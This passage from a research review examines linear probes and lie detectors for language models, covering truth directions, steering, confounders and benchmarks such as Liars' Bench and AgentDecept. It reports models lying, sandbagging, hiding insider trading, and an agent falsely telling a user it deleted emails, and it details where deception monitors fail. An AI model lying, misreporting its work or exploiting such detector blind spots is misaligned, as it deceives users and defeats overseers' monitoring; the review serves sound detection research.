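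The most direct evidence that a model uses a truth direction comes from *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true, and removed t_G, the general direction from Bürger and colleagues' method, at layer 20. This flipped 18.1% of the answers. The direction probably encoded more than the model's upcoming answer, because it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 even though only about 40% of the model's answers were correct.

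They also split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using only a few of its features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with t_G flipped about 7% of answers. Removing 16 that were aligned with t_G and also had a strong estimated influence on the answer flipped 12%. So the features a probe weights most heavily need not be the ones that most affect the model's answers. Removing random features flipped less than 1%, but this baseline is easy to beat because most features are inactive on any given statement.

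*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports an experiment on 25 prompts where Minerva-7B stated a falsehood. Removing a true–false probe's direction never restored the correct answer, but removing the direction for the false word itself restored it 11 times. Jiang's objection applies here, because another direction may have preserved the information.

The results also depend on the layer. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. Belrose and colleagues found the opposite order in BERT, where erasing part-of-speech information had its largest effect at layer 11, later than the layers where probes were most accurate. Researchers who choose a layer by probe accuracy may therefore pick the wrong one for testing whether the model uses a direction.

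### Pushing along general and specific directions

Steering replaces an activation x with x + αw, where α sets the size and sign of the push. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 15 and tested it on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

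Pushing along the domain-specific directions raised this gap by 0.05 on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny. If the correct answer starts out ten times as probable as the wrong one, they make it 10.5 or 9.3 times as probable. Even on the questions where the model was most confident, the shifts were only about +0.10 and −0.11. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest and do not report the effect of pushing along random directions.

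The results do not fit well with the explanation mentioned earlier, that the general direction is only a sum of domain-specific ones. If a small push along each part helps, a small push along the sum should help too, unless some of the parts do harm. The general direction's effect was also larger in magnitude than the average specific direction's, so it was not inert. Finally, the specific directions in this test were those left after INLP had removed the general one, so they are perpendicular to it and cannot add up to it.

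Their other explanation is that SimpleQA tests factual recall, whereas the general direction also carries information about sycophancy. This is supported by the fact that the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A simple check would be to steer with a general direction fitted without the sycophancy data.

This may also be a poor test for a marker of truth. Such a marker would describe a statement the model is processing, so strengthening it could make any answer look truer without indicating which answer is right. Consistent with this, strengthening the general direction raised the probability of both answers, and it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

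### The best probe is not the best push

The small effects may also come from steering with directions chosen to classify. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ δ

Here Σ_W is the covariance of activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and δ is again the difference of means. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for other variation in the data, as a good classifier does. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of δ.

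The experiments tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, and on the sentiment of reviews. Pushing harder along a direction usually has a larger effect on everything, so the directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well, but directions between them steered better than either. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference of means as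 the direction that probed best.

Marks and Tegmark's example shows why. Pushing along the probe (1, −1) also changes the second number, which truth never affects. Sadeghi and Becker note that multiplying such a probe by the covariance matrix of the activations recovers the difference of means. In this example, that gives (1, 0), the correct direction.

Ying and colleagues steered along directions that INLP derives from classifiers, so their experiment may understate the effects of both the general and the specific directions. Sadeghi and Becker took their truthfulness directions from TruthfulQA alone, so their results do not show whether general or specific directions would work better.

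The effect of a push can also depend on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that biased a model towards answering "yes" in simple contexts. For one set of questions about chakras, the same push had one effect with no preceding text and the opposite effect after a long conversation.

### Whether a truth direction must be one the model uses

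A claim that a model represents truth along one direction, in the stricter sense of "represents", should require evidence that the model uses that direction. Otherwise any readable by-product would count. But failure to steer a model along a direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles step by step. By the end of the model's working, probes could predict whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. No direction they tried consistently improved the model's reasoning, including vectors they had optimised for that purpose. Even if the model uses its own estimate of success, a fixed vector may be unable to supply a missing calculation.

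Erasure is the better test, provided that researchers remove the difference of means instead of the probe's direction, then train new probes within each domain to check that the information is gone. Researchers can test whether a direction is shared by fitting it on some domains and measuring the effect of erasing it on another. If erasing a direction fitted only on arithmetic changed the model's true-or-false answers about cities, a combination of separate markers could not easily explain the change. Tiwari and colleagues derived their direction from the same topics they tested, so their result shows that the model uses something along t_G, but not that it is shared across topics.

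A lie detector only reads the model's activations, so a direction the model doesn't use works just as well if it tracks the lies the detector needs to catch. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring even if they are useless for steering. Whether the model uses the direction would matter more if developers trained the model against its own detector, because training could remove an unused direction without making the model worse at its tasks.

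## Tests that set truth against what usually goes with it

A lie detector needs a direction that tracks lies, not something that usually accompanies them. If truth and another feature coincide in every training example, more examples of the same kind cannot show which of the two a probe tracks. Several researchers have therefore built examples in which the two features differ, some to test probes and some to train them.

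### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) reduced the problem to a simple game. The system prompt sets a flag to 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe cannot find the value by predicting the letter. The probe reads the activation just before the answer and predicts the flag's true value.

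Suppose a researcher trains the probe only on ally trials. In these trials, the game prescribes the true value as the answer, so "the true value" and "the prescribed answer" give the same training labels and therefore the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". Testing on new ally trials does not show which of the two the probe tracks, because the labels agree there as well.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. If we score the probe against the prescribed answer instead of the truth, every pair of trials that was in the right order is now in the wrong order, and the reverse. Ties count as half either way. Hence

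AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

For example, suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.5 to two rival trials with the flag at 1, and 0.4 and 0.9 to two with the flag at 0. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for truth (0.5 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two always sum to one, whatever the model does. A truth AUROC near zero therefore means that the probe predicts the prescribed answer very well, and doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

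Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Over three training runs of the model, final-layer probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three runs.

The mixed probes had two advantages: about twice as many training trials (700 against 350) and labelled examples of the model lying. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may not have such examples. Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers of trials. Extra data alone seems unlikely to explain the result, though, because a probe that is only short of data should score near 0.5, and a score of 0.006 is an almost perfect ranking in reverse.

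More seriously, the prompt states the flag, so the mixed probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. On one Gemma-2-9B model, a mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it was probably not reading a copied token. But none of the models lied reliably in the harder version, so that version does not reproduce the main result.

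Training on allies alone does not always give a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, and ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models. In another experiment, Jayabahu prompted Llama-3.1-8B to lie to rivals and varied the wording of that instruction. Two ally-only probes were fitted under different wordings and tested under one of them. Both classified new ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Perfect accuracy when the model is honest evidently does not show how a probe will perform when the model lies. Probes trained only on statements without "not" failed in the same way.

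### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on existing lie detectors. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, which gave 8,916 responses. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each persona got about 100 questions on topics it is wrong about, such as whether bleeding a feverish patient weakens the patient.

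Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on these responses. But every true response followed the assistant's system prompt and every false one followed a persona's, so a probe that only detected the prompt would have had an AUROC of 1. The researchers therefore placed both responses after the same persona prompt. In this shared-persona condition, the true response breaks character and is unlikely to be given by the model.

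They also built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one suspected confounder. The likelihood test is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. By the last round, the prompt contains so many wrong answers that the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in all 100 pairs. In the persona belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt leaves it free to agree or disagree with her. In the compliance test, the prompt requires a number in square brackets, and a correct answer in round brackets is paired with a wrong answer in square brackets.

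The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The first nine rows show eight probes from earlier work and a chat-adapted version of one of them.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare facts, plain and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
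| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, 129,776 responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
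| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Facts in a chat plus forced-wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe fell below chance on at least one of the three confounder tests. All but one failed on compliance, and the exception had an AUROC of zero on persona belief. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that because developers train models to be honest, a false statement also breaks a rule, and a probe may detect the broken rule. Some training sets increase this overlap. In the chat version of the facts, for example, the user asks the model to state a fact, so every false statement also disobeys the request. However, the compliance test consists of short sums with the wrong brackets, so it covers only a narrow kind of obedience.

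In the shared-persona condition, the true response was out of place because the model had not written it in that context, but this is not enough to explain why the probes did badly. When the researchers placed both responses after the assistant's prompt instead, the false one was out of place, yet seven of the nine earlier probes did better than after the persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991.

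### A large dataset with one kind of contrast

DolusChat is by far the largest of these training sets. It pairs a truthful and a deceptive response to the same prompt, so the label can't be predicted from the prompt alone, and the probe's AUROC was almost the same with and without a shared persona. Yet the probe's compliance score on Llama was the lowest of all, at 0.032. The same training data gave 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. Even with more than a hundred thousand training responses, whether the probe followed truth or compliance when the two conflicted depended on the model.

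The deceptive responses also differ in style from the truthful ones. Some of those printed in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) contain stage directions, such as a nervous laugh or a lowered voice, which a probe could learn to detect. In the same paper, DolusChat detectors for two Llama models almost always scored a lie told under instruction above the truthful response to the same prompt, but they performed at or near chance on lies the models told unprompted.

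The sample of unprompted lies was small, and some of the lies were subtle. In one example, an AI system is supposed to conceal that explosives passed through its checkpoint, but the response labelled deceptive reveals this almost as openly as the truthful one. The detectors may therefore have missed few real lies. Still, the gap suggests that training a probe on many examples of one contrast may not enable it to detect another.

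### Adding forced-wrong answers

Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe uses much simpler material, statements about city locations, Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements. Each topic appears as plain statements, negated statements and "forced-opposite" questions. In a forced-opposite question, the system prompt might tell the model always to answer "No" before the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supplied both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labelled "Yes" as honest. The false reply had more than 99% of the probability, so the true reply in these examples is unlikely and also breaks the instruction.

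With both answers under the same persona, this probe scored 0.976 on Llama, 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. The probe trained only on plain and negated facts in a chat had scored 0.215 on Gemma 4 in the same condition. On Llama, the improvement came from the forced-wrong format, not the third topic. Removing the chemical symbols from the training data left the score at 0.975, but also removing the forced-wrong answers lowered it to 0.885 and lowered the compliance score from 1.000 to 0.105.

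The choice of token mattered as well as the contrasts in the data. On Llama, the probe for bare facts improved from 0.607 to 0.898 in the shared-persona condition when the researchers read the marker at the end of the model's turn instead of the statement's last token. This change helped more than the forced-wrong answers did.

The perfect scores on the confounder tests are not very surprising, because the researchers designed the training set to remove two of the three confounders tested. The shared-persona score is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. But the true response in that condition is improbable and disobedient, and the training data had already set probability and obedience against truth.

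Passing the three tests does not guarantee success elsewhere. On Gemma 4, Cooney's "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but 0.171 in the shared-persona condition. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain. The model may process the question "Did you lie?" in character, so that the flat-earther persona would be lying when it calls the Earth round.

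The shared-persona condition also doesn't control for the style of the responses. The true response about the Moon landing cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the false one opens with "It's obvious that". Training a classifier on the wording of some responses and testing it on others would show how well wording alone predicts truth. A probe might learn to detect a persona's voice if it is trained on theatrical lies, but probably not if it is trained on plain facts.

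### More domains or different domains

The worked example from earlier in the report can show why breadth and decorrelation are different remedies. Let the shared truth direction have strength g, and each domain's own direction strength s. Now add a confounder, which moves activations by h along a direction c that is perpendicular to the others. In some domains true statements move towards +c, and in the rest they move towards −c. If m is the average of these signs over k training domains, a difference-of-means probe is

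w = g u + m h c + (s/k)(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

On a new domain, its AUROC is

Φ(√2 (g² ± m h²) / √(g² + m² h² + s²/k))

with a plus sign if true statements there move towards +c and a minus sign if they move towards −c. The table uses g = 1, h = 2 and s = 3.

| Training domains | Confounder in training | New domain, confounder goes with truth | New domain, confounder goes against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
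| 1 | Goes with truth | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Goes with truth in all | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 40 | Goes with truth in all | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Goes with truth in half | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | Goes with truth in half | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 40 | Goes with truth in half | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Adding domains that share the confounder makes the probe depend on it more. Pooling shrinks the domain-specific parts of w but leaves the confounder at full strength, so the probe gets better on ordinary held-out domains and worse on those where the confounder reverses. Training on two domains where the confounder correlates with truth in opposite directions gives a better score in the reversed case than training on forty where the correlation has the same sign. The probe trained on the two opposed domains scores lower wherever the confounder would have helped, so a developer who looked only at ordinary held-out domains would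 wrongly choose the probe that relies on the confounder.

A difference-of-means probe also needs training data in the right proportions. In von Klinski and colleagues' data, truth goes with obedience in two formats out of three, so m would be 1/3. With the strengths used in the table, g² − m h² is still negative, so the probe would still score below chance in the reversed case. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which does not have to follow the average and can give the confounder no weight.

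Diverse training data does help when a probe trained on one kind of example does poorly on others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Cutting the training set from 590 to 80 generated conversations lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for the stakes and harm probes, but by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

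Probes for stakes, harm and following instructions needed similar numbers of examples to learn a kind of conversation. About 7 to 11 generated examples of a kind were enough for half the possible improvement on that kind. The probes differed in how well training on one kind transferred to the others, with a median AUROC on the other kinds of 0.98 for stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for following instructions. Checkervarty concludes that training on many kinds is necessary for instructions and nearly redundant for stakes. Liu and colleagues likewise gained more from adding tasks than from adding examples of each task.

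But high transfer could come from a confounder. When Checkervarty used real conversations, the three medians fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Conversations that one language model writes from one prompt may share incidental features that real ones do not, and a probe that learned those features would seem to need very little variety in its training data.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested decorrelation directly on probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with casual user requests, so the evaluations always have a rigid format. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained this way labelled 94.5% of user requests as evaluations when Devbunova rewrote them as benchmark questions. It detected none of the evaluation prompts written as casual conversation. Training on all four combinations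 of purpose and format cut the false alarm rate to 7.2% and raised detection of the conversational evaluations to 100%.

However, the new probe had seen other examples of all four combinations during training, and the conversational evaluations came from a single dialogue dataset. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset and to tell genuine benchmarks from rewritten requests, without finding anything the two kinds of evaluation have in common. After decorrelation, the probe could no longer use format as a shortcut, but the test does not show what it used instead.

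### Correct answers that the model rejects

Some properties that usually go with truth are closer to what a lie detector needs than truth is. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* compares an answer's correctness with the model's own judgement of it. Four models answered questions about maths and films several times each, then judged whether their answers were correct. The paper focuses on right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong ones that it confidently endorsed. The probes read the last token of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it.

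Directions fitted only to correctness labels followed the model's opinion. When fitted on one subject and tested on the other, they tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose correctness moves the activation by ±α along one direction, the model's opinion moves it by ±β along a perpendicular one, and the model endorses 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The difference of means then has components of 2α along the correctness direction and 0.8β along the opinion direction. A wrong but endorsed answer outscores a right but rejected one by 1.6β² − 4α² on average, which is positive if β is more than about 1.6 times α. The labels record only correctness, but opinion enters the probe because it correlates with them.

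The paper then fitted separate directions for opinion and correctness. In the conflict cases, the opinion direction transferred between subjects with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44. This supports the earlier explanation that detectors of a model's own mistakes transfer poorly because the signal that carries over between subjects is closer to the model's opinion than to correctness.

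That would help a lie detector, which has to track belief. But the experiment covers only confident judgements on questions for which the model gave both right and wrong answers. The direction could also represent something less than belief, such as how fluent an answer is or how committed the model is to it.

### Whether forced-wrong examples reveal truth or teach a combination

Forced-wrong examples at least don't change what the label means. Every label in von Klinski and colleagues' data records whether the answer is correct, so a direction for factual truth could fit all three formats. The label's meaning varied in the pool that Ying and colleagues used.

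A probe might still fit them in another way. The true answer follows the prompt in the plain formats but goes against it in the forced-wrong format. The probe may have learned to give higher scores to answers that follow the prompt when the prompt is neutral, and to answers that go against it when the prompt pushes towards falsehood. This rule is another XOR, but a linear probe could still read it if the model represents following the prompt slightly differently under the two types of prompt.

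This combination would pass nearly every test in the table. The true response breaks character under a shared persona, goes against the scoring rule in the quiz, and has the wrong brackets in the compliance test. With the original prompts, the true response follows a neutral prompt and the false one follows a persona, so the combination would rank them correctly there too.

The two explanations imply different results when a prompt that usually pushes towards falsehood happens to favour the truth. For example, one could ask the flat-earther whether Paris is in France, or tell the model to always answer "No" and ask whether oxygen has the symbol Ne. A truth direction would still rank the true answer higher, whereas the combination would rank the false one higher. Von Klinski and colleagues chose only questions that their personas get wrong, and their forced-wrong prompts always demand the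 wrong answer, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct. Adding such cases to the training data would also break the correlation that the combination depends on.

The probe more likely found a direction for truth, or for the default assistant's belief, because it transfers so widely. The forced-wrong replies were single words about simple facts, but the probe also classified full sentences about astrology, phrenology and the Moon landing in three models. If it relied on the combination instead, it would have to detect something common to "always answer with No" and "You are a dogmatic medieval physician". Its weakest results on Llama were for the wizard (0.892) and a citizen of the Star Trek federation (0.894), and on Gemma 3 the wizard's score fell to 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model may entangle facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts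 about the real one.

In Jayabahu's game, mixed training on allies and rivals also removed the ambiguity from the labels, and the probe was perfect on new trials of the same game. But when directions trained on stated flags were applied to a version in which the model had to infer the flag, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one Gemma model. New probes trained on that version reached 1.000, so the information was present along another direction. That model lied to rivals in only 23.5% of the trials, so the two versions differed in behaviour as well as in the source of the flag. Even so, the mixed probe had learned to detect a flag stated in the prompt, and this did not carry over to a flag the model had to infer.

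## Tests on lies that models produced themselves

Most of the probes described so far learned from statements that researchers wrote or selected. A lie detector in use would have to classify on-policy responses, meaning text that the tested model generates itself, and the lies in it would differ from the training data in subject, style and motive. Detectors tested on such lies separate some kinds from honest answers very well, but for other kinds they almost always score the honest answers as more likely to be lies. Even when a detector ranks most lies above honest answers, it may catch few of them at a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging many honest answers.

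### From instructed statements to insider trading

Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They introduced a kind of probe that is trained on simple facts to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues later varied this kind of probe.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on responses the model generated in situations that gave it a reason to deceive, including insider trading, role-plays and deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging, although its training data were plain facts about things like blue whales.

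They also measured how many lies the probe caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. They reported at least 96%, but Cooney could reproduce this for the role-plays only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

The code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the ordinary answers, but the probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens. Pooling gives long answers more weight than short ones. Suppose 98 answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two answers have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 9,810 tokens score 3, so a threshold just above 0 flags about 0.1% of tokens but 2% of answers. Correcting the threshold lowered the number of lies caught, so the original must have been too low and probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary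 answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small choices, such as the layer, could change the detection rate a lot.

They also reported that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. In later tests, it often flagged fiction and harmless role-play, so it may partly detect that a text involves invention or deception, whether or not the model is lying.

When Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 over ten datasets of on-policy responses. On sandbagging it was 0.518, barely above chance. The lowest score came from questions about known facts under pressure to lie. The model's small size would not explain a score so far below 0.5, though a larger model might represent deception more clearly. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about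 software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which fits the failures on compliance in the persona tests.

### Why a high AUROC can go with few catches

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied false reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. They put the agents under pressure in 477 task variants, for example with a threatening notice, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. After using up its query limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails but told the user it had deleted every eligible thread. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions. Among the runs it could decide, the judge found deception in 25% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and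 none of those by Claude Opus 5.

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect explicit false claims and tested it on 37 runs that contained one and 295 that did not. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only seven of the 37 (18.9%). It caught 57% at a threshold that flagged 2%, and all 37 at one that flagged 5%.

The two results are compatible because AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one deceptive and one honest run, and there are 37 × 295 = 10,915 such pairs. The strict threshold missed 30 deceptive runs, so any honest run above it scored higher than all 30. Seven honest runs above the threshold would put only 210 pairs in the wrong order, or 1.9% of the total. A few honest runs with very high scores therefore hardly lower the AUROC, but a threshold high enough to exclude them also misses most of the lies.

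Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but catches per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. Given the AUROC of 0.979, at most seven honest runs (2.4%) can have scored above a threshold that missed 30 of the 37 deceptive runs. If false alarms were independent across turns, a rate of 1% per turn would have affected about 15% of honest runs. The catch rate is less certain because there were so few deceptive runs, and its 95% interval is about 9% to 34%.

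How many lies a detector catches at a given AUROC depends on the spread of the scores. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate is

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The share is lower if honest answers, which cover every subject a model may be asked about, vary more in their scores than lies do.

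| AUROC | Lies caught, equal spread | Lies caught, honest scores spread twice as widely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13% | Under 1% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% may still be too high where lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are lies and the detector catches half the lies, it flags those 50 along with 999 honest responses.

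The probe in AgentDecept also read the activations of a different model from the one that had lied. A Gemini model wrote the transcripts, and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed them. The probe's success therefore shows that a model reading a transcript represents something that correlates with false claims, perhaps the conflict between a claim and an earlier error message, but it is not evidence that a model writing a lie represents it as a lie.

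### Liars' Bench and its hardest set

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test detectors on more varied lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all generated by four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters or by fine-tuned versions of them. The benchmark classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by the subject of the belief that the lie contradicts (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026, *Beyond Liars' Bench*).

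| Dataset | Why the model lies | What it lies about |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The prompt tells it to deceive | Whether a statement is true |
| Convincing game | The prompt tells it to convince the user of something | Itself, such as whether it is an AI |
| Insider trading | It has misconduct to hide | Its reasons for a trade |
| Harm-pressure choice | The user has a harmful purpose | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question |
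| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The user has a harmful purpose | Whether it knows such an answer |
| Gender secret | Fine-tuning taught it to keep a secret | Whether it knows the user's gender |
| Soft trigger | Fine-tuning taught it to answer wrongly after certain phrases | The answers to yes-or-no questions |

The benchmark's lies vary in both reason and subject, and one can change while the other stays the same. The lies in the harm-pressure sets, for example, share a reason but differ in subject. This variation helps test whether different kinds of lies share a direction, because a detector that works only on instructed lies, or only on lies about facts, should fail on some of the sets.

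The benchmark sets each detector's threshold so that the detector flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Al Zami and colleagues report that, at that threshold, probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets.

The hardest dataset is the harm-pressure knowledge report, in which the model lies by denying that it knows a hazardous answer it has already shown it knows. Al Zami and colleagues took the knowledge denials in their tests of persona directions from this dataset. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on it, which means that in about 88% of pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the probe ranked the honest answer as more deceptive.

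Moustafa and colleagues found similar scores on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and concluded that the model represents false denials and direct fabrications in opposite ways. The wording of the replies could explain the result more simply. Checking only whether Llama's reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scored every denial as honest and every claim of knowledge as deceptive would therefore have an AUROC of 1 − 0.916, or 0.084, without detecting anything about what the model knows. Llama's score of 0.12 is close to that. A probe might score replies this way because admitting to dangerous knowledge looks like misbehaviour, while a denial looks like the cautious reply that developers train models to give.

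The same dataset shows a second way for a threshold to fail. A probe trained the same way but placed at Llama's middle layer generally scored the lies higher than the dataset's honest answers. It still flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold, because their scores were below the top 1% of scores on ordinary requests. Setting the threshold on each dataset's own honest answers avoids this problem. Even then, none of six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested caught half of the lies on any of the four models at a 1% false-alarm rate.

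### Transfer to kinds of lie the detector never saw

Moustafa and colleagues added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, the dataset of paired truthful and deceptive responses, to standard training data and tested the resulting probes on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression on Mistral at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The last column is for probes trained on half of the test dataset and tested on the other half, with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" added after each response.

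| Test dataset | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the test dataset (early, later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

A linear probe can therefore separate lies from honest answers in every dataset, but usually not along a direction learned from other lies. The high scores in the last column may partly reflect wording or prompts, as the example of the denials shows. More flexible probes did not consistently do better than logistic regression.

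Moustafa and colleagues also report the share of lies caught at the default threshold, but not the false-alarm rate. On harm-pressure choice, the later-layer probe caught 76% of the lies, but it must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers. Its AUROC of 0.31 means that at most 31% of the pairs of a lie and an honest answer were in the right order. If the probe flagged a share f of the honest answers, at least 0.76 × (1 − f) of the pairs were in the right order, so f must be at least 0.59.

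Moustafa and colleagues then compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three. The mixture was never the best on any test dataset, and at the early layer it was the worst on average. The first finding is weak evidence against diverse data, because a mixture rarely beats whichever alternative turns out to be best on each dataset. Coming last on average is stronger evidence, but the result comes from one model and one source of training lies, and they did not test the differences for significance.

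Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how the amount of training data affects transfer. They trained small neural networks on the instructed lies in Liars' Bench, where the system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. With 3,000 transcripts and activations from throughout the model, AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on other kinds, but the results varied widely. On Llama, AUROC fell by 0.18 on the convincing game, in which the prompt may also tell the model to lie, and by 0.49, to chance, on harm-pressure choice.

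More training data slightly lowered transfer. The AUROC on new kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then fell by at most 0.03 on average, while the AUROC on instructed lies kept rising. An auditor who looked only at the results on instructed lies would have missed the decline. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra data let the network fit details of instructed lying, including traces of the system prompt.

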